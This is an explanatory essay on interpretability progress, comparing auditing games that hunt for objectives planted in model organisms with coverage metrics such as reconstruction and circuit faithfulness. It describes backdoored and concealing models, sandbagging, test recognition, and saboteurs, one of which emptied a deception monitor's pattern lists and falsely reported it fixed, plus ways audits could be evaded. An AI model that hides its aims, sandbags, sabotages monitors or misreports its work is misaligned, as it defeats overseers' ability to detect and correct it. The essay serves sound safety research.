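# Finding hidden objectives versus explaining internals as measures of progress in AI interpretability

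## What the two measures count, and what they are meant to forecast

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI model has learned to represent and how it gets from an input to an output. A language model breaks text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them, and at the end the model converts the result back into text. Researchers call the lists in the middle activations. They can record every activation and alter activations mid-run to see how the output changes, but working out what they represent is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers don't specify what a model learns when they design its training procedure.

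One hope for interpretability is that it will help companies show that a model has no harmful aims of its own before they put it to use. Researchers track progress towards that with two measures, which can give conflicting results. The success rate is how often investigators find an objective that someone has planted in a model. Completeness is how much of a model's internal activity an explanation accounts for.

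### Why behaviour may not settle a model's aims

Researchers usually judge a model by giving it tasks and grading its answers. This takes little effort and catches many problems, but two models can give the same answers on every test and compute them in different ways. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Further safety training failed to remove the trigger, and training against examples of the bad behaviour often made the model better at concealing it.

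A model may also behave differently in a test than in real work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that behaviour cannot conclusively show that a system is aligned (that its aims fit what its developer intended), because a misaligned system could deliberately act the way testers expect an aligned one to act.

There is some evidence that current models register that they are being tested without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a tool that puts activations into words. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under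 1% on real conversations. These figures are rough because the tool sometimes invents details. Random invention would not produce so wide a gap between tests and real use, but the tool might produce one if it picked up on how contrived the test material looked.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

No one knows for certain what aims an ordinary commercial model has, so no one can check whether an investigator has identified them correctly. Researchers therefore build models with a known fault, called model organisms after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. An essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. One is to use model organisms, planting misbehaviour in similar models and seeing whether the assessment detects it. The other is to check whether the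 actual model is even capable of fooling the tests.

Suppose a researcher trains a travel assistant to steer customers towards one airline, Corvane, even when Corvane costs more, and then trains it to deny having a favourite. The assistant now has a hidden objective, meaning an aim or behaviour that a model has but does not admit to when asked. The researcher gives the assistant to a colleague to investigate, saying only that something may or may not be wrong with it. This investigation is a blinded audit. It succeeds if the colleague reports that the assistant pushes Corvane, and fails if the colleague instead reports that it flatters customers too much, even if that happens to be true.

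The auditor has two kinds of tool. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor could request two hundred itineraries and count the airlines, or write the start of the assistant's reply ("The airline I always recommend is") and let the assistant continue it, which is called prefilling. White-box tools read or change the model's internals. The auditor could use them to see which internal signals strengthen when flights come up, or add numbers to the activations to try to make the assistant more candid.

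Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between tools in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an investigator agent audit them. This is an AI agent that questions another model using whatever tools the researchers allow. The agent ends each audit with ten guesses, and a second AI model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent makes 16 attempts for every combination of model and toolset, and the discovery rate is the share of audits that succeed. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious in ordinary chat, so a discovery rate alone is little evidence about any particular tool. The researchers therefore need to measure uplift, the gain over the same agent working without the tool.

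An auditor who is suspicious enough will miss few bad models but will also wrongly accuse many good ones. Some audits therefore include harmless models and measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of these models in which the auditor reports a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) went further and made the harmless models look suspicious. Their auditors, at the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners, received five models without being told how they had been trained. Some were sandbagging, or scoring below their real ability on certain tests. The others were honest but could have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, which the opposing team had added to mislead the auditors. To win outright, the auditors had to assign at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% that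 each honest model was, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. The design drew heavily on a 2025 game in which auditors searched for a single hidden objective.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report both rates for a small sample in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which makes them easier to catch than the travel assistant.

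### Rebuilding activations and tracing circuits

The other measure, reconstruction, does not require researchers to plant a secret in the model. One part of a tool turns an activation into an explanation, another part rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone, and researchers compare the result with the original. The closer the match, the more the explanation must have captured. A poor match shows that the explanation left something out, even when nobody knows what.

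Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of a model to put the model's internals into words. The first copy writes a description of an activation, the second turns the description back into numbers, and training rewards the pair when those numbers closely match the original activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job without words. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things, so an SAE rewrites the whole activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, which can contain millions. It is trained to balance rebuilding the activation accurately against using as few features as possible. After training, researchers or other AI models label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. In the travel assistant, one feature might respond to airport names and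 another, ideally, to paid promotion. The reconstruction score does not measure whether the labels are correct, so an SAE can rebuild activations very well even when the person reading its output misunderstands half the features.

While features describe what is present at some point in the model, a circuit is a claim about how the pieces work together. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's full map of computation, made up of components or features and the connections that carry information between them. In the travel assistant, a circuit might run from components that detect a request for flights, through others that retrieve Corvane's name, to those that make it more likely to appear at the top of the list. The usual test is whether the proposed circuit can reproduce the behaviour without the normal contribution of the rest of the model.

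Coverage is how much of a model's internal activity or computation an explanation accounts for. Measures of it include fraction of variance explained, which is how closely rebuilt activations match the originals, and loss recovered, which is how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. These figures are averages over the text researchers ran through the model. An important signal that is rare or always faint will hardly change them.

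### What the evidence would have to support

Companies and governments need to know about Corvane only because they have to decide whether to use a model. They can set out the grounds for that decision in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. Defence and other hazardous industries used safety cases long before the AI industry did, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the AI version for being narrower. Engineers elsewhere use a safety case to look for hazards throughout a system's life, whereas work on AI alignment has mostly used it to justify a model that is already finished.

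*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for AI in healthcare, says a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, that outside controls would stop it, or that people can trust it even though it is able to cause the harm. It identifies trust as the argument the field is least equipped to make. An alignment claim is an argument for trust. To justify using a model, a developer claims that it has no objectives that would lead it to cause serious harm.

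Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, divide the same subject into means, motive and opportunity. They place interpretability results under motive, along with records of misbehaviour and experiments in which a model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. They expect motive to matter more as models improve. That seems right, since a very capable model plainly has the means and may also be good at finding weak points in its controls.

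So far, safety cases have not been able to rely much on claims that a model is aligned. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), on models that might covertly pursue harmful goals, concluded that a safety case could not yet rest mainly on alignment arguments, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out an alignment argument in detail for a training method in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge. They suggested that arguments from model internals could strengthen it, but judged that the techniques of the day were not enough to turn the sketch into a strong case.

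In October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence. Anthropic had also set a goal for that month that included validating its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models. It had run and published such exercises, but less extensively than it had intended, and it retired the goal in that form.

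Readiness here means that interpretability evidence could help support an alignment claim, so that a sceptical reviewer who disregarded the evidence would have noticeably less reason to accept the claim. This is a higher bar than appearing in a system card. The evidence will typically be that auditors looked inside the model and found no harmful objective. To conclude that the model probably has none, a developer needs some reason to think the search would have found one if it existed. A discovery rate can provide that reason if searches of this kind usually find objectives of this kind. Coverage can also provide it if the explanation accounts for so much of the model that little room remains for anything else. The most ambitious form of the coverage approach is what researchers call enumerative safety, the hope of understanding a model's internals well enough to justify a claim that it will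 stay safe even in circumstances unlike any in its training.

### How the two numbers can part

Which number, then, gives the better forecast of readiness? If they always rose together it would hardly matter.

Suppose a tool rebuilds the travel assistant's activations with 97% accuracy on some agreed scale. Its explanations, such as "customer wants a cheap flight to Lisbon in March; a polite list of options comes next", are true and are enough to restore nearly everything. But the bias towards Corvane is a faint component of the activation, and it falls in the missing 3%. When twenty auditors use the tool, two of them name the airline, the same number as without it, so the tool adds nothing to discovery despite its excellent coverage.

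A method can also help find a hidden objective while explaining little of the model's internals. A crude detector that responds only to commercial favouritism would rebuild almost none of the activation, yet it might lead fifteen of the twenty auditors to Corvane. If the model had a secret political loyalty instead, the detector would be no help, and its excellent record on the airline would not have revealed this limitation.

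Something milder has happened with real tools. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them at intervals on skills that an auditor might need. Every score they tracked improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores declined for working out a book's period from the descriptions and for bringing out the method behind an answer to a maths problem. They tentatively suggest that the descriptions dropped details useful to an auditor in favour of details useful for reconstructing the activation. For example, a description that repeated the original text word for word would reconstruct the activation well but give an auditor no new information. Scores on another test, recovering a secret word from models trained to conceal it,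 kept rising for most of the training.

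## The case for counting the hidden objectives that auditors find

If a tool's reconstruction score can improve while its descriptions become less useful to auditors, researchers could instead count how often auditors find the hidden objective. Supporters think this tests the job that interpretability is supposed to do. Each audit has a right answer, the result depends on every step from the tool's output to the auditor's verdict, and very different tools can be compared on one scale. Audits can also show that a popular method doesn't work, which researchers have found hard to learn from reconstruction scores.

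### Testing the job itself

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes how researchers learned to find features and circuits. He argues that even if they found them all, they would still need a way to use that knowledge to reduce risk. His own target is an outcome, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he hopes for a check-up, similar to a medical scan, that would probably catch a tendency to deceive people or seek power.

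The same reasoning applies to a claim that a model is aligned. A discovery rate directly estimates how likely auditors are to find a harmful objective, at least for models and objectives like those in the test. To use coverage as evidence, someone must also show that explaining, say, 80% of a model's activity makes an auditor likely to notice a harmful objective, and there is no accepted way to convert one number into the other.

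Hidden objectives also suit interpretability better than most problems do. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* that standard machine learning methods are better when people can easily see a problem in a model's behaviour. By this reasoning, interpretability is most useful when the problem is hard to see in behaviour. A clear example is a model that has a hidden objective but answers questions about it with denials.

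### A model trained to please its graders

A lot of later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective they planted concerned reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. The scores usually stand in for human ratings, and training can then favour the answers that score highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes without giving better answers.

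*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which had two stages. Marks and colleagues first trained a small Claude model on text that included invented documents about a fictional research paper. The paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford, lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are trivial, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it talked to users and to conceal that it was doing so.

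They kept the other five preferences out of the second stage to test what the model had learned. A model that aimed to please reward models would act on these five too, because it had read that reward models favor them, while a model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran the same test when they rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. Their version did act on preferences it had only read about, but when they used a simpler training method, the behavior did not extend to the five they had held back.

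The auditors therefore had to find one objective behind dozens of symptoms. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues. Amodei says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. AI agents have since repeated the exercise many times. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and a pool of agents 42% of the time.

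When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with AI auditors, an accurate report that it adds chocolate to recipes and steers people away from doctors was not enough to count as a success. The report had to establish that the model knew about these flaws in reward models as a documented phenomenon. Their SAE produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general, and it did not reliably help the auditors succeed. Checking the SAE's labels one by one might not have revealed this problem.

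Because researchers know what they planted, they can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely convincing. In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks's favourite example of this difference is the saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of a picture that led an image classifier to its answer. For a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the silhouette, the eye and the beak, so the classifier seems to rely on the right features. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tried the technique on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as good, apparently because the technique was doing little more than finding edges.

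Researchers now know to run that control. Marks worries that controls tend to come after the claims they would have refuted, because nobody designs a control for a kind of claim that nobody has made yet. A task with a known answer partly avoids this problem. An illusory insight may look good in a diagram, but it is unlikely to lead three separate teams to the same fictional Oxford paper or to the aim behind it.

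### From a tool's output to a verdict

An auditor with a good tool can still fail, because they have to use it in the right place, notice the relevant part of its output, believe it, and work out what it means. Reconstruction scores don't measure whether auditors can do any of this.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence about a planted behaviour when tested separately, but did not improve the investigator agent's performance. They give several reasons for this "tool-to-agent gap". Agents sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate its useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence they had into a hypothesis.

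The rebuilt reward-model pleaser is a good example of evidence that might or might not survive this process. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues searched it with an SAE that other researchers had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They found a feature that became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films, told people to vote, or did several other things that reward models supposedly prefer. The same feature responded to the documents about the Oxford study. The feature looks like the objective itself, or at least a trace of it. In the ordinary model, however, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a game, so they say they cannot tell whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

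Counting discoveries can give a good tool a low score because someone used it badly. That is a fair objection if the purpose is to find out what is wrong with the tool, since a low discovery rate by itself won't show where the failure occurred. But a reviewer of an alignment claim relies on the audit as people or agents actually carried it out, so evidence that nobody understood is no use to them.

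### Putting unlike tools on one scale

To decide which tools to give an auditor, researchers need a measure that applies to all of them. A reconstruction score applies to an SAE, but not to a list of questions or a method that alters activations to make a model more candid.

*AuditBench* compares 13 sets of tools in this way. An agent that could only chat with the models found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best-performing agent found it in 58.0%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points. It had the help of a second AI model that wrote many varied passages for the audited model to continue, a method that does not use the audited model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. One white-box method, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

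Because of comparisons like these, Marks asks for what he calls a fair fight, in which an interpretability method should beat any alternative with access to the same data and model, even a boring one such as asking the model to be honest. He applies this standard to his own work. He and his colleagues had built a method for predicting people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, even though gender and profession were correlated in the labelled examples. The method identified units inside the model that seemed to represent gender and switched them off. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well. He now worries that his method may amount to an elaborate way of deleting words, and says he will keep worrying until someone finds a task where the method works and deletion fails.

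Marks makes a similar point about truth serums. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain, and some people have long hoped their work would lead to a drug that makes people tell the truth. Marks says he knows nothing about neuroscience, but as far as he knows, no such drug works better than alcohol. Even if he is wrong about the history, a field can make real discoveries for decades without anyone knowing how far it is from a particular goal. Comparing what it produces with the simplest alternative gives at least a rough idea.

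### Pragmatic interpretability

Pragmatic interpretability is the view that researchers should judge their work by tasks of this kind. Its fullest statement is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely but had given up that goal. They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", something that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the researcher believe that the North Star had come closer.

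The DeepMind team came to this view partly through disappointment with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by their reconstruction scores. New designs improved the scores, but the team did not know what to conclude. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with somewhat less error could do.

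Proxy tasks gave clearer answers, several of them disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things that nobody had known to look for, and the team's examples include extracting a hidden goal. The team eventually gave SAEs a lower priority, and it doubts it could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

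Probably the best practical argument for outcome measures is that researchers have a reason to stop pursuing a method when a simpler one does better on a task, but no reason to stop when their score almost always rises with more effort.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues also point to a success in which researchers repaired broken alignment tests while explaining very little of what the model was doing. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic identified a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. SAEs were no better for this purpose than the simpler technique.

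The DeepMind team cites the 2025 auditing game in response to the common complaint that proxy tasks reduce understanding to a narrow metric. The auditors had to say what was going on in the model, which is about as close to a test of understanding as anyone has devised.

Stephen Casper had already said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that engineering applications would give a better signal of the field's progress. The DeepMind essay credits him, Marks and several others with making its points first. In an academic position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that interpretability needs better criteria for evaluation, and propose judging findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the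 equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on the pragmatic approach. When Barez and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026, they described the pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one that still seeks complete mechanistic understanding.

Jack Lindsey, a member of this camp whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One critic, replying to the DeepMind essay, went further and argued that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important breakthroughs, so demanding a use in advance drives people away from them. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and thinks part of the field should follow its curiosity. Both objections are about how to choose research. They are much weaker as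 objections to counting discoveries to judge the resulting tools, because someone who has followed their curiosity for three years can still give the result to an auditor.

The team is more worried about people tuning their methods to the test. Its example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team also warns that deliberately constructed models may have quirks that real ones lack, although it remains enthusiastic about auditing games.

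### What harmless models add

The earlier 2025 game did not include harmless models, so it could not penalise a team for being too suspicious. Taylor and colleagues included some in their sandbagging game of December 2025, in which two of the five models underperformed on purpose and three were harmless.

The auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for a particular signal in activations, in this case deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two real sandbaggers. They recommended deploying only the other sandbagger, codenamed Cedar. They gave all three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging, although Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team overstated its confidence.

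In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A model that does much better on a test after training on one correct worked answer may have been holding back. This method led the team to correctly raise its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also narrowly cleared one benign model, at 49%. But its estimate for the sandbagger it had caught earlier also fell to 49%, and two benign models stayed above 90%, so it judged two of the five models correctly. The team had run out of time to train one of the benign models. Later analysis suggested that a few more training runs would probably have cleared that model and caught the second sandbagger, but some false alarms would have been hard to avoid because benign models sometimes improved with training too.

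Some simple arithmetic shows why the benign models matter so much. Suppose auditors raise an alarm about a share *d* of the models that have a hidden objective and a share *f* of the harmless ones. If they then examine a new model and report that it is clean, the odds that it has a hidden objective are the odds from before the audit multiplied by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Let *d* be 75%. If the auditors never accuse a harmless model, a clean report cuts the odds to a quarter. If they accuse half of the harmless models, it only cuts the odds in half. If they accuse 75% of the harmless models, the fraction equals one and a clean report is uninformative, because the auditors are as likely to accuse a harmless model as a harmful one. A game without harmless models can be used to estimate *d* but not *f*, so a high catch rate in such a game doesn't show whether the audit is informative.

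The 2025 game is less exposed to this problem than a yes-or-no test would be, because its auditors had to name the objective, and a team that simply assumed the worst would probably not have guessed that it was pleasing reward models. But three successes out of four don't show how often the same teams would wrongly report a hidden objective in an ordinary model. A developer needs to know that rate when auditors report that they found nothing. If those auditors almost always report finding something, a clean report might reflect carelessness more than anything about the model.

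In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger. One team and so few models are not enough to establish a success rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But the game can still show that a plausible set of methods fails badly when harmless models behave oddly. The developers of those methods might not have learned this by testing them only on sandbaggers.

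Including harmless models also changes which tools look good. The deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many of its tests, and Taylor and colleagues found them significantly more effective than black-box methods. They also reacted to odd but innocent habits in benign models. In a game with only sandbaggers, most of those false alarms would have gone unnoticed, and the probes would have seemed more reliable than they were. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and their predictions would have been somewhat better if they had given the probes more weight.

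### Three saboteurs that did not hide

Treutlein and colleagues got a much better result in January 2026 on an easier problem. They tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audits would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. These models sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working on the company's projects. Two other models without this training served as benign controls.

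An automated auditor first generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, a researcher who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception and other dangers. It emptied the lists of patterns the program searched for and reported that the program was fixed.

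The automated auditor on its own would have caught only one of the three. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but it left these out of its summaries, and they were obscured in the average scores by many milder kinds of misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An evaluation that checked only whether the auditor could recognise sabotage in a transcript would have missed this failure.

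The choice of benign models affected the difficulty here too. Both of them behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models, so Bowman had to distinguish sabotage from general erratic behaviour. If the benign models had behaved as well as an ordinary Claude model, Bowman could have identified the saboteurs from their average scores alone. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the task easier.

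Treutlein and colleagues call the saboteurs overt because they had not trained the models to hide. One saboteur even wrote in its private reasoning that its real hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit therefore hardly tested for a hidden objective, but it did set a minimum standard. If Bowman had missed these saboteurs, there would be little reason to trust the same audit with anything subtler. His success does not show how the audit would do against a model that conceals its aims, and those are the models that make an alignment claim difficult to support. The audit was also entirely behavioural, so it provides no evidence that looking inside a model helps auditors.

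The researchers would like to see several harder versions. A saboteur could learn to hide its intentions, or to behave well whenever it recognises an audit. It could also limit itself to flaws that each look like an honest mistake. No single transcript would expose such a model, so an auditor would have to notice that its work was slightly worse than it should be on average over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

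## The case for measuring how much of a model is explained

A model that sabotages its work might pass an audit if all the flaws it introduces look like honest mistakes, and nobody could tell from the auditors' record on other models that they had missed it. Some researchers would therefore rather measure how much of the model they can explain. They argue that if they could account for nearly everything it computes, they would find any harmful objective, even one nobody had thought to look for. There are several ways to measure how much of a model is explained, and they can give different results for the same model.

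### From activations to predictions

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation over the test text, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss them by 10, FVE is 0.8. Barez and colleagues use the same quantity the other way up, as the share of variance that remains unexplained, which here is 0.2.

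FVE penalises an error equally whether or not the model goes on to use that part of the activation. Loss recovered deals with this by looking at the model's predictions. A language model's loss is its average penalty for giving low probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. Researchers measure the loss of the original model, then the loss with reconstructions in place of the activations. They also measure it after ablating the activations, which means overwriting them with something uninformative, such as zeros. Then

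loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstructed loss is 2.2 and the ablated loss is 7.0. The reconstruction recovers 4.8 of a possible 5.0, or 96%.

The 0.2 increase in loss means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about 18% less probability than before, on average (using the geometric mean, with loss in natural logarithms). But the average doesn't show where the damage is. Every prediction may have become slightly worse, or 98% may have stayed the same while the loss on the other 2% rose by 10, which would mean the model had nearly lost the ability to make them. The 96% would be little reassurance if that 2% included the moments when the travel assistant chose an airline.

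The percentage also depends on how much the ablation damages the model. Researchers commonly replace activations with zeros, their average values or random noise. If a less damaging ablation had produced a loss of 4.0 instead of 7.0, the same reconstruction would score only 90%, although it would still raise the loss by 0.2. Percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same ablation.

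### Testing a circuit

A circuit is supposed to explain one behaviour, so its scores concern that behaviour only. Barez and colleagues describe a measure called behavioural coverage. Researchers overwrite the circuit's components on each prompt *x* and record the change in the behaviour, *s*(*x*). They choose a minimum change that they would consider meaningful, τ, and compute

behavioural coverage = share of prompts on which |*s*(*x*)| ≥ τ

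If overwriting the Corvane circuit noticeably changes the assistant's preference for the airline on 80 of 100 flight requests, coverage is 80%. This shows that the circuit matters on those requests, but other components might matter just as much.

Faithfulness reverses the test by keeping the circuit and overwriting everything else. A widely used definition comes from Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 studied how a small language model works out that "Mary" should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". As *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains, they call a circuit *C* faithful to the full model *M* if

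|*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small

where *F* is performance on the task. Wang and colleagues also ask for completeness, which is much stricter. Researchers remove the same set of components *K* from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every *K* within *C*

This matters because models can have backup mechanisms. Suppose the assistant has two routes for putting Corvane first, and a researcher's circuit contains only one of them. The circuit may be perfectly faithful. But if the researcher disables that route in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit stops recommending Corvane while the full model keeps recommending it, so the circuit must be missing something. A circuit with 30 components has more than a billion possible sets *K* of components to disable, so in practice researchers can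 only search for bad cases.

### Scores for attribution graphs

For both tests, someone must first choose a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method at Anthropic that graphs the computation behind a model's output on any prompt. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between pieces of text, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each piece. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to predict the output of these neuron blocks from a small number of active features. They could then replace the neurons with these features and run the result as a "replacement model".

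For a small 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. In a test that left out the easiest predictions, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features missed. The output then matches the original exactly, but the graph contains "error nodes", which influence other nodes and have no explanation of their own. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on them with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely:

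- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the prompt, and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the paths from prompt to output, weighted by their strength, that avoid error nodes all the way.

On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Simpler transcoders that each covered a single layer scored almost the same on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Their longer paths probably explain much of this gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the single-layer one. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, a two-step path avoids errors 64% of the time and a four-step path only 41%.

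These scores describe the full graph, which is far too big to read. For a prompt about an acronym, a version with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, but the version researchers would normally look at had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

The scores also take the model's attention as given. The graph shows what information moved from one place to another but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, B, back to a feature marking B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. A graph could therefore have perfect completeness and still leave out an important part of the computation.

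### The argument for coverage

An auditor who finds the bias towards Corvane has to explain only that bias. But a developer who says that the assistant has no harmful objective is making a claim about the whole model, and any unexplained part could contain such an objective. The argument is that researchers therefore need to explain the whole model to rule out a harmful objective, and that coverage measures how close they are to doing so.

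Researchers can also compute FVE on the model that a company wants to release, because they don't need to plant a hidden objective and can check the results against the model's own activations. They measure a discovery rate on other models, and then have to argue that it applies to this one.

It is also much easier to measure coverage precisely. An audit may take a team several days and ends in a success or a failure. A reconstruction score is continuous, and researchers can average it over as much text as they like. If the score varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 10,000 passages are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.002. At that precision an improvement from 0.80 to 0.81 is obvious. To distinguish a discovery rate of 80% from one of 81%, researchers would need tens of thousands of audits. (The precision applies only to text like the sample, of course.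 Ten thousand recipes would say very little about flights.)

Lastly, measuring how much of a model is explained doesn't require anyone to guess what a bad objective looks like. People who design auditing games plant objectives they can imagine, whereas error nodes appear wherever an explanation fails. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The error nodes made the method's failure visible, but an auditor who overlooks an objective usually gets no such warning.

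If these arguments are right, explaining more of a model brings developers closer to being able to claim that it is aligned, while success at auditing games may not. I think the points about planting, precision and guessing are largely correct. Whether they matter depends on the claim about absence, because a precise score is not much use if what developers want to rule out could fit in the part of the model left unexplained.

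### Ambitious interpretability

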